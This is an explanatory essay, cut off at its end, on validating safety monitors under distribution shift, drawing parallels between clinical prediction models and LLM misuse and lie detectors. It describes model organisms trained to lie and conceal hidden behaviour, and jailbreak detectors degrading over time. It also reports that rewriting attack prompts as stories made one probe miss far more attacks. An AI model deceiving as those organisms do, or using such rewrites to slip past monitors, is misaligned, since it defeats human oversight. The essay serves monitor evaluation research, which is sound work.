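# Testing safety monitors on other models, deployments and institutions

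## What it means to test a monitor on data from elsewhere

A safety monitor scores cases for risk of a danger and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals installed one such monitor, the Epic Sepsis Model, to warn staff of sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Its vendor, Epic Systems, reported that it ranked patients correctly by risk in 76 to 83% of comparisons, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan and found that it did so in 63%.

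Companies that run large language models face the same problem with the monitors they use to catch dangerous requests or dishonest answers. Medical statisticians have studied the problem for longer and have most of the terms for describing it.

### Scores, thresholds and alarms

In AI, a monitor usually scores an exchange with a language model. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use the term "subject model" for the model whose outputs or internal states a detector reads, which distinguishes it from any second model that does the judging.

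One common type of monitor is small enough to write down. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind detects requests for help with cyber-attacks. Their monitor is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the subject model's internal states. As the model processes a prompt, it turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, *x*. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each list by a set of learned weights, *w*, averages the results over all *n* tokens, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function σ:

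score = σ( (1/*n*) Σ *w*·*x* + *b* )

If the score is above the threshold τ, the company can intervene instead of letting the model continue its answer. The Epic model works the same way with different inputs. It calculates a score for every patient every 15 minutes, and in the Michigan test a score of 6 or more counted as an alarm. The counts below follow from the totals Wong and colleagues published.

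| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor flags, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 6,128 of 35,903, or 17%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 843 of 6,971, or 12%. Machine-learning papers often also report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false positive rate). Here it is 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

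Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the danger is. If sepsis had occurred in 1% of the stays instead of 7%, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, only about 2% of alarms would have been correct. A monitor can therefore become much more annoying at a new site even if it tells cases apart as well as before.

The 63% in the Michigan test is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), normally written 0.63. It is the probability that the monitor gave a higher score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show whether the threshold is badly placed. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues,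 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its estimates were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay the same, but doctors who followed the model would advise even women at extreme risk against advanced surgery.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for the ovarian model, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated properly. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Either threshold can be wrong in a new setting where scores run higher or lower.

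### Internal validation

Scoring a model on the data used to build it overstates its performance. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, using data from a trial of 20,207 injured patients. They built models to predict death within 28 days from four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten columns of random noise. A model built on all the patients had an AUROC of 0.815, while models built on small samples and scored on those same samples had AUROCs ranging from 0.7 to just under 1. The small-sample models had fitted chance patterns in their samples, which statisticians call overfitting.

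Internal validation corrects for this by testing on data from the source used for development, in one of three usual ways:

- A held-out split sets aside part of the data, often at random, and tests the finished model on it.
- Cross-validation cuts the data into *k* groups, usually five or ten, builds a model on all but one, tests it on the group left out, and repeats until each group has had its turn. The average is the estimate.
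- The bootstrap draws a new sample of the original size from the data, with replacement, so that some patients appear twice and others not at all. The developer builds a model on that sample and scores it both there and on the original data. The gap between the two scores measures the optimism. Collins and colleagues recommend at least 500 repetitions, after which the developer subtracts the average gap from the original flattering score.

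Critics of randomly splitting a dataset argue that a small one leaves too few cases to build the model and too few to test it, while a very large one leaves little overfitting to detect. Random splitting also tempts researchers to split again until they like the result. But the alternative, resampling, can mean rebuilding the model 500 times, which is often impractical for a large neural network, so machine learning researchers still use a single split.

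All three methods successfully estimate how a monitor will perform on more cases from the same source. De Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*, call this step necessary but not sufficient for safe use in a clinic. Developers sometimes call the held-out part "independent" data. Collins and colleagues reject the label because both parts came from the same place, even though no patient appears in both.

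The word "validation" also causes confusion because it has different meanings in machine learning and medicine. In machine learning, developers use a "validation set" to tune a model or choose between models, and a separate "test set" for the final evaluation, as Alpers and Westphal (2026) point out in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*. In medicine, "validation" means the final evaluation.

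### External validation and its axes

External validation tests a finished monitor on data from a source that played no part in its development. Some sources differ from the development data much more than others. Writing about clinical prediction rules, Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019) say in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* that the more the new patients differ from the original ones, the stronger the test of whether a rule generalises. A stronger test of generalisation can still be the wrong test for a particular use. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) complain in *Targeted validation* that researchers commonly pick external datasets because they are easy to get, when users need to know how the model performs in the setting it is meant for.

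It therefore matters which differences a test covers, but many papers are vague about this. Alpers and Westphal read 90 publications from 2021 that seemed to report an external validation of a clinical model, and only 50 specified which kind of transfer they tested. De Hond and colleagues sort tests of clinical models by time, place and clinical domain, but tests of language model monitors need two further axes.

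**Later time.** *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of models for kidney injury acquired in hospital. The models were built on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tracked up to 2012. Their AUROC held at roughly 0.75, but they increasingly overestimated the risk over the years. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used one month of data from 2023 to train a detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a language model's safety training. They did not retrain it, and its false negative rate, the share of jailbreaks it missed, rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. The arrival of new jailbreaks was partly simulated, because the researchers sampled many of them from a public website in proportion to users' votes.

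**Another hospital or product.** Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues also report a test of several ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 in specialist oncology centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 in the others. For a technology company, the equivalent of another hospital is a second product that uses the same language model. Kramár and colleagues took the ordinary traffic for training their probes from one Google product, and the ordinary traffic for setting the threshold and testing from another.

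The data may come from **another population of patients or users**. A model built for adults may be used in a children's ward, or one built for surgical patients in the emergency department. For a misuse monitor, the equivalent might be a move from casual chat to programming, where much innocent work looks like an attack. Kramár and colleagues also tested this kind of change. They left coding prompts out of the harmless traffic that helped set the threshold, then used only coding prompts as the harmless traffic in the corresponding test.

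A monitor can be tested on another subject model. Cooney and colleagues, for example, ran lie detectors on 31 open-weight language models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The closest medical parallel is a change of instrument, such as a scanner from another manufacturer. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues warn that even a better instrument can make a prediction model perform worse.

A hospital can feed images from a new scanner to its old model, but a probe's weights are fitted to the internal states of one particular language model, so moving to another normally means training the probe again. The test then evaluates the procedure for making the monitor. Alpers and Westphal insist on distinguishing the performance of one fixed model from the expected performance of a learning procedure. A good result for the procedure does not guarantee that any single probe trained with it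 will work.

Test data can also differ in how the bad behaviour was produced. A researcher can get a language model to lie by instructing it to, or by training it until it lies without instruction. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on both kinds of lie. The three detectors that do not read the model's written reasoning had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones.

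Medicine has no exact match for this, because researchers don't create sepsis cases for a test, but the definition of sepsis does change between hospitals. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician acted. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one US health authorities apply, and left out scores that came after clinicians had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. So some of the drop from Epic's figures may be due to these differences in method rather than to Michigan's patients. Similarly, when a monitor is tested on lying models from a new source, what counts as "dangerous" in the data can change.

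### Found cases and manufactured ones

A hospital that tests a sepsis alarm cannot choose its patients, so those with and without sepsis appear in their natural proportions. The positive predictive value from the test therefore reflects the alarms that staff would get in practice.

AI laboratories often have no real examples to test on. Cooney and colleagues note that nobody has examples of the case that worries them most, a highly capable model with bad aims of its own. They therefore make substitutes called model organisms, which are models trained to show a bad behaviour so that detectors can be tested on them. They write a description of the hidden behaviour, have an ordinary model answer about 2,000 questions while following it, clean up the answers with a second model, and then train the first model on the result with the description removed. One of their model organisms treats the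 user as a woman. It uses feminine word forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

Misuse is easier to find in real traffic than scheming is, but privacy rules keep most outsiders from seeing that traffic. Even people with access fill gaps in their data with examples made by hand. Kramár and colleagues, for example, had security experts write and label attack prompts, and they made long attacks by inserting harmful requests among whole repositories of code.

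The makers of an artificial test set choose its proportions of harmful and harmless cases. About one in six prompts in the jailbreak collection of Piet and colleagues is a jailbreak, and a positive predictive value calculated at that rate would be useless to a company whose real rate is far lower. Sensitivity and the false positive rate don't depend on these proportions, so they are more likely to hold elsewhere, provided the artificial cases resemble the real ones.

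It is hard to check whether a model trained to state a falsehood is actually lying. It may have come to believe the falsehood, or it may have learned the sentence as a reflex, and neither is the kind of lying that a lie detector is meant to detect. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence that the models in seven existing families of model organisms held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Hospital labels can also be unreliable, even though the diseases are real. In one exercise that Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues cite, seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on 52 of them.

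### External validation is not a test against evasion

The discussion so far assumes that nobody is trying to beat the monitor. Piet and colleagues say explicitly that their attackers either don't know about the detector or don't design their prompts around it. The jailbreaks in their data changed because people were trying to get past the language model's safety training, and the detector performed worse as a side effect. Testing on these jailbreaks is still external validation, since it measures performance on cases as they arrive.

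In a test against evasion, the tester searches for cases on which the monitor fails. Kramár and colleagues ran a mild version by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite each attack prompt as a story containing the harmful request. The probe they selected for further experiments missed 9% of the plain short attacks and 42% of the rewritten ones. Gemini had a single try and no feedback, but a method that repeatedly revised each prompt in response to feedback did not do significantly better. A determined person with many attempts might still find weaknesses that both methods missed. Good results at ten new sites would not rule that out, because ordinary users rarely write the prompts that a motivated attacker searches for.

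Medicine has little to teach about evasion, because sepsis does not adapt to avoid detection. Medical monitors can, however, change the data unintentionally, which is a milder problem. If an alarm leads doctors to treat high-risk patients early and the treatment works, some of the predicted events never happen. The model then appears to overestimate the risk, and, as Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues point out, nobody can observe what would have happened to those patients without the alarm.

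## Why a random split of the data cannot reveal a shift

After a random split, the training and test data share any peculiarity of their source, such as an old scanner or an odd way of labelling, so a monitor that relies on that peculiarity still does well on the test.

*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes an entry to a text-analysis competition. Its developers trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, to classify exchanges as safe or unsafe. The model scored 0.834 on their validation data but 0.448 on the competition's test data, which had a different distribution. They came third by instead using a hand-written rule that labelled an exchange safe if the request was benign or if the answer matched one of over 100 patterns typical of refusals.

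### What the held-out score estimates

Let *x* stand for everything the monitor reads about a case, and let *y* be 1 if the case is dangerous and 0 if it is harmless. The development source has a joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), which gives the probability of each combination. If ℓ is the penalty for a mistake, the average penalty that a monitor *f* incurs on cases from this source is its risk under P:

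R_P(*f*) = Σ P(*x*, *y*) · ℓ( *f*(*x*), *y* )

The average penalty on a random held-out sample is a good estimate of this quantity. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares such a test to a contract about the model's average performance on future data from P. The estimate can be quite precise. If the penalty is 1 for each error and the sample has 10,000 independent cases, Hoeffding's inequality puts the observed error rate within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with at least 95% probability.

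In deployment, however, cases come from another distribution, Q(*x*, *y*), and the risk that matters is R_Q(*f*). The two risks differ by

R_Q(*f*) − R_P(*f*) = Σ [ Q(*x*, *y*) − P(*x*, *y*) ] · ℓ( *f*(*x*), *y* )

Held-out cases from P contain no information about Q. Collecting ten times as many would narrow the margin from 1.4 points to 0.4, but it would not change the difference between the risks on P and Q. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) states formally that Hoeffding's inequality does not hold when the test cases and the later cases come from different distributions, so the usual guarantee no longer applies.

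### Four kinds of shift

P and Q can differ in several ways, and it helps to split the joint distribution into two factors. There are two ways of doing this:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) · P(*x* | *y*)

Here P(*x*) describes the mix of inputs, and P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a case with inputs *x* is dangerous. P(*y*) is the prevalence of the danger, and P(*x* | *y*) describes the mix of inputs among dangerous cases and among harmless ones. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) classifies shifts by which of these factors changes.

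| Shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate (case-mix) shift | P(*x*) | P(*y* \| *x*) |
| Prevalence shift | P(*y*) | P(*x* \| *y*) |
| Changed relation | P(*y* \| *x*) | often P(*x*) |
| Changed definition or measurement | how people record *y* | possibly everything else |

**Covariate shift** happens when the mix of cases changes, but any given case is as dangerous as it was before. Castro and colleagues imagine a program that outlines brain tumours, which is trained mostly on scans of older patients and then used on patients of other ages, whose brains differ in size and appearance. For a language model monitor, the new cases might be much longer prompts. A 50-token request for malware is just as dangerous inside a 100,000-token prompt as on its own, but a probe that averages over all the tokens may miss it, because the request contributes 0.05% of the average.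 Kramár and colleagues designed a probe called MultiMax for long prompts, and it classified them more accurately than probes that average.

Covariate shift can also lower a monitor's AUROC even when all its risk estimates are correct. Suppose that half the patients at one hospital have a 5% risk of sepsis and half have a 50% risk. A monitor that estimates each patient's risk correctly has an AUROC of 0.78. At another hospital, half the patients have a 20% risk and half have a 30% risk. The monitor still estimates each patient's risk correctly, but its AUROC is only 0.57 because the patients' risks are closer together.

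**Prevalence shift** is a change in how common the danger is, while dangerous cases and harmless cases each look the same as before. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a disease that is more common at one hospital than another but causes the same symptoms at both. A jailbreak detector faces the same shift when developers move it from a test collection with many jailbreaks to a product with hardly any.

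The assumption that P(*x* | *y*) stays fixed is most plausible when the thing being detected causes the inputs. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends it for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. But not every medical label works this way. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether someone could change the label by editing the image. Editing a scan would not change a biopsy result, because the disease causes the image, but it would move a radiologist's outline of a tumour, because the image causes that label. The same test applies to language model monitors. The text causes the label if raters decide whether a prompt is harmful by reading it, whereas if a model writes a false answer because it intends to deceive, the intent being detected causes the text.

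**A changed relation between inputs and outcome** means the same inputs now imply a different level of danger. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* mentions revised treatment protocols. If a hospital starts treating an infection earlier, patients with the same blood results on admission may become less likely to develop sepsis. For language models, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of asking which team Lionel Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 may answer Paris Saint-Germain, although he has since moved to Inter Miami. A monitor for false answers trained on the same old data could pass the outdated answer and flag the correct one.

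A new scanner or a new version of the subject model can also change the relation, because a pattern that indicated danger in the old pixels or internal states may be a poor sign of it in the new ones.

**A changed definition or measurement of the outcome** is easy to overlook because the patients or prompts may not have changed. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift, and point out that centres in an international project may use slightly different grading scales, or that senior radiologists may label the images at one centre and trainees at another. Hospitals also disagree about which patients have sepsis, and researchers disagree about when a model is lying. For misuse monitors, the definition often comes from a company's usage policy. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) observe in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that ready-made safety classifiers apply the policy they learned in training,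 which may differ from that of the company deploying them. A medical publisher and a children's education company might label the same question about drug doses differently without either being wrong.

A test score measures agreement between a monitor and a particular set of labels. For example, a monitor might flag 100 of 1,000 patients. Under a broad definition of sepsis, 100 patients have it and the monitor has flagged 60 of them, so its sensitivity and positive predictive value are both 60%. Under a narrow definition, only 50 have it and the monitor has flagged 40 of them, so its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 40%, although the patients and alarms are the same.

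A random split hides such disagreements because the same annotators, with the same habits, labelled both parts. Castro and colleagues warn that a model trained on hand-drawn outlines learns to copy how the annotators draw rather than to find the true anatomy. It can therefore get an excellent score on held-out data by copying the annotators' mistakes.

The literature uses the terms for these shifts inconsistently. "Conditional shift" means a change in P(*y* | *x*) in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, but a change in P(*x* | *y*) in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). "Concept shift" covers both a real change in the relation between *x* and *y* and a change in the definition. If the relation has changed, the developer has to learn the new one, but if only the definition has changed, two sites may first have to agree on what they want to detect.

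Shifts also occur together. In the brain tumour example, the researchers used a high-resolution scanner and the clinic uses a weaker one, so the images differ. The ages of the patients and the proportions of tumour types differ too. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* warns that a method designed only for covariate shift, or only for a changed relation, cannot correct a combination of the two.

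A company can detect some shifts without labelling any data, for example by comparing this month's prompts with last year's and seeing that they have become longer. But if the prompts look the same and only their meaning or the policy has changed, comparing prompts will not reveal the shift. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until someone supplies correct labels, which may take days or weeks.

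*Available Guardrails* (2026) compares two kinds of shift in systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When the share of requests outside a system's scope rose to 30%, the accuracy of the answers it gave fell to 0.753. Correcting exactly for the new share raised accuracy to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed but the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), did not, comparing old and new inputs gave no information for a correction. Even with fresh labels, the system stopped answering once the shift reached 10% severity.

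### Three failures worked through in numbers

Two hospitals contribute 1,000 patients each to a dataset. At Hospital A, 300 patients (30%) have the disease, and at Hospital B, 20 do (2%). A useless score uses the hospital as a shortcut, giving everyone at Hospital A a 1 and everyone at Hospital B a 0.

The score's AUROC on the pooled data is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counted as half. The sick patient comes from Hospital A with probability 300/320, or 0.94, and the healthy one comes from Hospital B with probability 980/1,680, or 0.58. Both happen in 55% of pairs, and the score ranks those pairs correctly. In another 43% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital and have the same score. The AUROC is therefore 0.55 + 0.43/2, or 0.76.

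A random split keeps the proportions roughly the same, so the AUROC on the held-out patients is also about 0.76. But within either hospital every patient has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.50, and a doctor at Hospital A can't use the score to decide which patients to examine.

A neural network may learn such a score without its developer intending it, because it can often identify where an image came from. John Zech and colleagues found evidence of this kind of shortcut in chest X-ray models. The problem can be even worse in misuse data. If every attack prompt comes from hired experts and every harmless prompt comes from ordinary users, a classifier that recognised only the experts' writing style would have a perfect AUROC of 1 on a random split.

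Suppose that a monitor's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for harmless cases and mean 2 for dangerous ones. The developer wants 1% false positives and so sets the threshold at 2.33. At a new site, every score moves up or down by 0.5, perhaps because a scanner was recalibrated or because a product adds the same long instructions to every prompt. The threshold then no longer gives 1% false positives.

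| | AUROC | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development source | 0.92 | 1.0% | 37% |
| All scores 0.5 higher | 0.92 | 3.4% | 57% |
| All scores 0.5 lower | 0.92 | 0.2% | 20% |

The AUROC stays at 0.92 because the shift doesn't change the order of the scores. But if the scores moved up, a company with a million harmless prompts a day would have about 34,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. If they moved down, the monitor would miss 80% of dangerous cases instead of 63%, and staff might see the drop in alarms as an improvement. A random split can't reveal the shift because the held-out scores have not moved. An external test wouldn't reveal it either if the researchers reported only AUROC.

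**A rarer danger.** A monitor has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 at every site. If π is the prevalence, its positive predictive value is

0.80π / ( 0.80π + 0.05(1 − π) )

Suppose a monitor flags 80% of dangerous cases and 5% of harmless ones. In a dataset where 10% of cases are dangerous, 64% of its flags are correct. In live traffic where 0.1% are dangerous, only 1.6% of its flags are correct, because out of 100,000 cases it flags 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 harmless ones. To get back to 64% while still catching 80% of dangerous cases, the developer would have to reduce the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.045%, or one harmless case in 2,200. Unlike a failure caused by a shortcut or a misplaced threshold, this one can be predicted without any new cases, provided that the developer knows the new prevalence and the two error rates stay the same.

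### A bound on the error at a new source

Since a monitor can fail at a new site in so many ways, it is natural to ask whether anything guarantees its performance there. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on the error at a new source, given labelled cases from the old source and only unlabelled cases from the new one. Write err_P(*h*) for the error rate of a classifier *h* on the development source and err_Q(*h*) for its error rate on the new one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier *h* in a chosen class H satisfies

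err_Q(*h*) ≤ err_P(*h*) + ½ *D* + 4 √[ (2*d* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ)) / *m* ] + λ

The term err_P(*h*) is the error on the development source, which a random split estimates.

*D* measures how far apart the inputs from the two sources are. For any two classifiers in H, we can compare how often they disagree on the unlabelled cases from each source. If they disagree on 5% of the old cases and 25% of the new ones, the difference is 20 points. *D* is twice the largest difference for any pair. *D* is not affected by differences between the sources that no classifier in H could detect, such as a change in image format that the software removes.

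The square root term allows for chance variation in the samples. It shrinks with the number of unlabelled cases from each source, *m*, and grows with the VC dimension, *d*, which measures how flexible the class of classifiers is.

The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, err_P + err_Q, that any single classifier in H can achieve on the two sources. If no classifier in H does well on both, λ is large and the bound guarantees little.

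The proof compares *h* with *h*\*, the classifier that achieves λ. The error of *h* on the new source is at most the error of *h*\* there plus the rate at which the two disagree there. By the definition of *D*, and ignoring chance variation, that rate is at most ½*D* higher than their disagreement rate on the old source. Their disagreement rate on the old source is at most the sum of their errors there. The error of *h* on the new source is therefore at most err_P(*h*) + ½*D* + err_P(*h*\*) + err_Q(*h*\*), and the last two terms sum to λ.

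Nobody can estimate λ from unlabelled cases, because it depends on err_Q(*h*\*), the error rate on the new source, and measuring an error rate requires correct answers. Suppose two companies receive identical prompts but their policies give opposite answers on 10% of them. *D* is zero because the inputs are the same. A classifier that follows the first company's policy perfectly has an err_P of zero but is wrong on 10% of the second company's prompts. Any classifier must be wrong for one of the companies on each disputed prompt, so λ is at least 0.10, but unlabelled traffic cannot reveal this. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states more generally that making the inputs from two sources look more alike may not be enough when no classifier has a low error on both.

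Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that someone with enough labelled cases to estimate λ would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. In their experiment on classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, they assumed that λ was negligible. This assumption is reasonable for reviews, because "excellent" is praise for both a book and a deep fryer, but it is harder to justify for a danger whose definition varies.

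The bound is also too loose to predict an error rate. To approximate *D*, the researchers trained a classifier to tell reviews of one type of product from reviews of another. When they used reviews of clothing as the new source and reviews of books or DVDs as the old one, the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. But more distant sources did lead to more errors on clothing, so the distance was still useful for choosing between sources.

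### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues point out that a random split may also fail to distinguish between monitors that would behave very differently elsewhere. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out performance. Which one it returns may depend on the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training data.

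A simple model of an epidemic shows how this can happen. Its two unknowns are the rate β at which infected people transmit the disease and the number of days *D* they stay infectious (unrelated to the distance *D* in the bound). In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so the data determine only this difference, not the two numbers separately. A β of 0.3 with 10 days of infectiousness gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.7 with 2 days. Both pairs fit the early data equally well and would pass a test on held-out data from those weeks. But with the first pair, 30% of the population is infected at the peak, compared with about 4.5% with the second.

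D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training. The copies had similar AUROCs on 3,712 ordinary test images. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, the AUROCs varied more, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Two of the copies had almost the same calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

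Their results for skin conditions were weaker. Ten copies of a classifier seemed to vary more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but chance could account for most of this. Only one skin type showed variation that looked systematic (*p* = 0.03), and the researchers treat the finding as exploratory.

The researchers also trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, from scratch, and then trained each copy 20 separate times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 resulting classifiers scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on a standard test. Their scores varied far more on sentences written to defeat shortcuts, such as assuming that two sentences with many words in common must agree, and the standard score was usually a poor guide to which classifier would do best on them.

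*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports something similar for reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. The 25 reward models in the study had similar accuracy on familiar data. But when two built on different pretrained models each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

Underspecification differs from the problem of a shortcut that improves predictions on the development data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on ink marks, which surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks helped to predict cancer in the development data, so any model that minimised its error there would have used them, whatever its random seed. With underspecification, models can do equally well on the development data with or without the shortcut, so one copy may use it while another does not.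 A developer who retrains a monitor after it passes an external test may therefore get one that would have failed the test.

It is less clear how much underspecification matters in practice compared with an overall drop in performance. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), the score of probes that estimate whether a language model's answer is reliable fell from 0.63 on familiar data to 0.35 on a different task. Scores varied more between seeds as the shift grew, but the pattern of decline was consistent. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real shifts, found little extra variation. The standard deviation between runs averaged 2.0% on familiar data and 2.6% on shifted data, excluding two datasets where small subgroups made the results noisy. *WILDS* suggests this may be because it provided training data from several sources and a separate shifted set for choosing between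 models. Underspecification may therefore be worst for developers who have only one source of training data.

### When an internal test is enough

Internal validation is still appropriate where P and Q are the same. Sperrin and colleagues give the example of T-MACS, a model that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. If Hospital A in Manchester wants to use such a model, and the developers built it on a large and representative sample of Hospital A's patients, a careful internal test is enough, and a test at other hospitals would add little. If Hospital B in London later wants the same model, it needs a new test on patients like its own. Researchers have tested T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand, but Sperrin and colleagues consider the result of little use for deciding whether to adopt it in Britain.

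A language model company would be doing the equivalent if it labeled a random sample of one product's traffic under its current policy, trained a misuse monitor on part of that sample, and used the monitor only on that product. The held-out part of the sample would then be a better guide to the monitor's performance than a well-known public benchmark.

The condition is strict, however. Collins and colleagues say that an immediate external test might be unnecessary if the development data are large and represent the target population, including in how the predictors and the outcome are measured. So similar patients are not enough if a research nurse took the measurements in the dataset and staff on a busy ward will take them later. Castro and colleagues suspect that truly random selection of cases is rare in practice, because people who collect data almost always prefer some cases to others.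 Many AI developers cannot meet the condition at all because they lack real examples.

Even Hospital A cannot test its model on next year's patients. Sperrin and colleagues point out that deployment always comes after validation, so a gap in time remains even if the data match in every other respect.

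## How an external validation study is designed and analysed

Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) divide an external validation study into five steps: find suitable data, compute the predictions, measure their accuracy, work out whether they would improve decisions, and report the results. Their article in the medical journal *The BMJ*, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, presents these steps as a minimum for any clinical model, including neural networks.

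In *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting postoperative hypotension*, for example, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with type 2 diabetes while they are in the recovery room after surgery. They developed it on patients treated at a military hospital in Wuhan, China, from 2012 to 2022, then tested it on 10,528 later patients at the same hospital and 2,156 patients at a second hospital 300 km away.

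### Freezing the monitor and finding the data

Testers first freeze everything that determines whether a case raises an alarm, including the model's weights, its threshold and the way its inputs are scaled. Gao and colleagues, for example, rescaled each measurement by its average and spread before giving it to the model. Recalculating those averages from the second hospital's patients would slightly change the model being tested. Riley and colleagues say that external validation means applying a model as originally specified, without refitting it. The threshold must also stay the same, because one chosen on the test data will look better on that data than anywhere else.

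Next, the testers define the target population, meaning the patients or prompts the monitor is intended for, and look for data that represent it. Even a large dataset may not be representative. UK Biobank, a British research database, covers only people aged 40 to 69, so a test on it does not show how well a model works for younger or older people.

The data must also contain the inputs as they stand when the monitor would run. A model for use before an operation can't rely on anything measured during or after it. Gao and colleagues met this requirement in their test, but they also suggest that doctors use the score before surgery to decide how to prepare a patient. Doctors couldn't calculate it then, because its 13 inputs include blood loss during the operation and breathing rate afterwards. The results apply only to predictions made once the patient has reached the recovery room.

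The outcome needs to be defined the same way as in the development data. Both hospitals counted a systolic blood pressure below 90 mmHg as the outcome. Riley and colleagues recommend checking a dataset with the questions in PROBAST, a tool for judging bias in studies of prediction models. One question is whether the people who determined the outcome knew the model's inputs. This matters for misuse monitors too, because annotators who see a monitor's score while labelling a prompt may defer to it, which makes the monitor look more accurate than it is.

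If some inputs are missing, the testers should follow the developers' instructions for filling them in. Most developers give no instructions, so Riley and colleagues suggest trying several plausible methods.

### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well the scores separate dangerous cases from harmless ones. The model of Gao and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.822 (95% confidence interval 0.805 to 0.839) at the second hospital, compared with 0.847 (0.840 to 0.854) in the later patients at the first hospital. Both groups had their operations from 2023 onwards, so a change over time is unlikely to explain the gap. Chance is not a good explanation either, although the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.04.

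The model missed 12% of the patients who developed low blood pressure at the second hospital, compared with 7% in the held-out part of the original data. It raised false alarms for 38% of the other patients, down from 48%. When misses rise and false alarms fall, either the scores ran lower at the new site or the threshold was different.

A test of a monitor that interrupts someone when its score passes a threshold should report sensitivity and specificity. Riley and colleagues consider these measures less relevant than AUROC and calibration, because a doctor can act on a predicted risk without a fixed threshold. That argument does not apply to a monitor whose interruptions depend on one.

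### Calibration intercept and slope

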